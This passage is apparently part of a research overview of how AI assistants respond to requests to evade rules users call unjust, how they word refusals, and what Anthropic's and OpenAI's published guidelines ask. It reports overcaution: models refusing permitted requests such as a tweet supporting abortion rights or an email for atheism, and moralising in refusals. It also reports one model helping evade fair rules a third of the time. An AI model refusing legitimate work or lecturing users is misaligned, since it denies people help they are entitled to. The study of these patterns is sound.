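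The moral reasons had some effect. Models helped in 24.6% of cases with a good reason, compared with 4.2% of control cases. The difference was larger when an answer didn't require knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to break into a computer. In those cases, models helped about 40% of the time when there was a good reason and about 7% of the time in the controls.

According to the judge, 56.5% of the unhelpful replies still considered whether the rule deserved to be followed. Pattison and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the models' moral reasoning and their behaviour. Human reviewers found that the judge credited models with this kind of reasoning too often, so the true figure is probably lower.

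| Model | Helped when the user had a good reason | Helped when the rule was fair |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |
| All configurations | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Lowest configuration (GPT-5.4 mini) | 7.7% | – |

Grok 4 was the most helpful, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules, so its helpfulness doesn't show better judgment. Pattison and colleagues rated the Gemini and Claude models best overall, although none of them often helped users evade bad rules while rarely helping them evade fair ones.

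Some of the unhelpful replies may not have been errors. The researchers kept only cases in which, according to another language model, a reasonable person would immediately agree that the rule was unjust. But an assistant has only the user's account to go on. A man who wants to get around a court order may describe it as an unjust attack on his right to protect his children. If the assistant accepts every plausible account, it will help him as well as the journalist. The experiment measures how models respond when the account is true, but it doesn't measure how well they can tell true accounts from false ones.

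Only 77 of the 1,290 cases involve faith groups, and these are about evading a group's rules. They don't cover ordinary religious requests such as prayers or advice on fasting. Most requests from activists don't involve breaking a rule either.

### Refusals that moralise

An assistant can be right to refuse and still sound sanctimonious. To study how models refuse, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave each of 16 models 200 prompts classed as harmful. The models refused 77% of the time, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort the refusals by the reason given.

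| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The model's own rules forbid it | 6% |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% |

The 70% figure overstates how often models preach. A reply such as "I can't help with that because someone could get hurt" gives an ethical reason without necessarily lecturing anyone. Li and colleagues recorded explicit condemnation of the request separately and found it in about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm. They argue that condemnation there could deepen a user's shame, but they did not ask users how the replies made them feel.

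Refusals have also become less apologetic. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in no more than 4%. Across the 16 models, assistants offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and provided a safer alternative in 39%.

Kind wording can also imply a judgement. When a user asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues classed this recommendation as empathy but noted that it also suggests something is wrong with the user. For someone who does have such thoughts, the recommendation may be the most useful part of the reply.

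Models from different developers also differ in style. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined sensitive requests that models handled very differently. OpenAI's o3 refused outright more often than the others, while Claude models tended to include at least some explanation. An explanation gives the user more information than an outright refusal, though it can also lead to more moralising.

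Li and colleagues' study measures the tone of refusals, not over-refusal, because its prompts were supposed to be harmful. But its examples include older models refusing to write a tweet supporting abortion rights and an email in favour of atheism. The over-refusal benchmarks don't report activist and religious requests like these separately. The two examples show that such refusals have happened, but not how common they were or whether newer models still make them.

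### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave, though the models may fall short of them. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its Claude models, mostly explains how to weigh competing considerations instead of listing rules. Under it, a user's stated reasons can make a request look more or less acceptable, though Claude usually can't verify them. The constitution also sets a few absolute limits. If a user argues persuasively for crossing one, Claude may admit that the argument is interesting but should still decline.

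The constitution also warns against too much caution, such as assuming bad intent on thin evidence, and lecturing or moralising when nobody asked. In Li and colleagues' study, 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals gave an ethical reason, the highest share of any model. This doesn't establish that the model was breaking Anthropic's guidance, because the requests were harmful and a brief reason for refusing isn't a lecture.

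OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The shopkeeper's question about shoplifting in *OR-Bench* comes from OpenAI, which used it in 2024 as an example of a request that a model should answer. The shopkeeper could be lying, but general advice on spotting thieves would give a real thief little help. The 2025 Model Spec also covers moral pressure to bend rules that users have no authority to change. For example, a user's claim that thousands of people will die unless the model complies should not affect how the model interprets such a rule.

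Both companies therefore let a good reason influence borderline decisions but not override the firmest limits. This is a sensible way to handle virtue language, since most people who mention duty or care mean no harm. Borderline cases remain difficult because the model has to estimate how plausible a reason is and how much damage would follow if it were false.

In one example, *SpecEval* (2025) compares models' behaviour with a written OpenAI rule that refusals should normally take one sentence and "should never be preachy". A user asked for help with a message to deceive a named employee. GPT-4.1 refused in one sentence, which followed the rule. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2 gave longer replies that criticised the request, and the evaluation marked both as violations. Because the rule was OpenAI's, those replies don't show that Claude disobeyed Anthropic's rules or that Gemini disobeyed Google's.

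The rule on short refusals also has a drawback. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained the decision or suggested something else. In their own tests, GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, roughly in line with the rule. By GPT-5.3, OpenAI's models had moved towards judging the request and offering an alternative.
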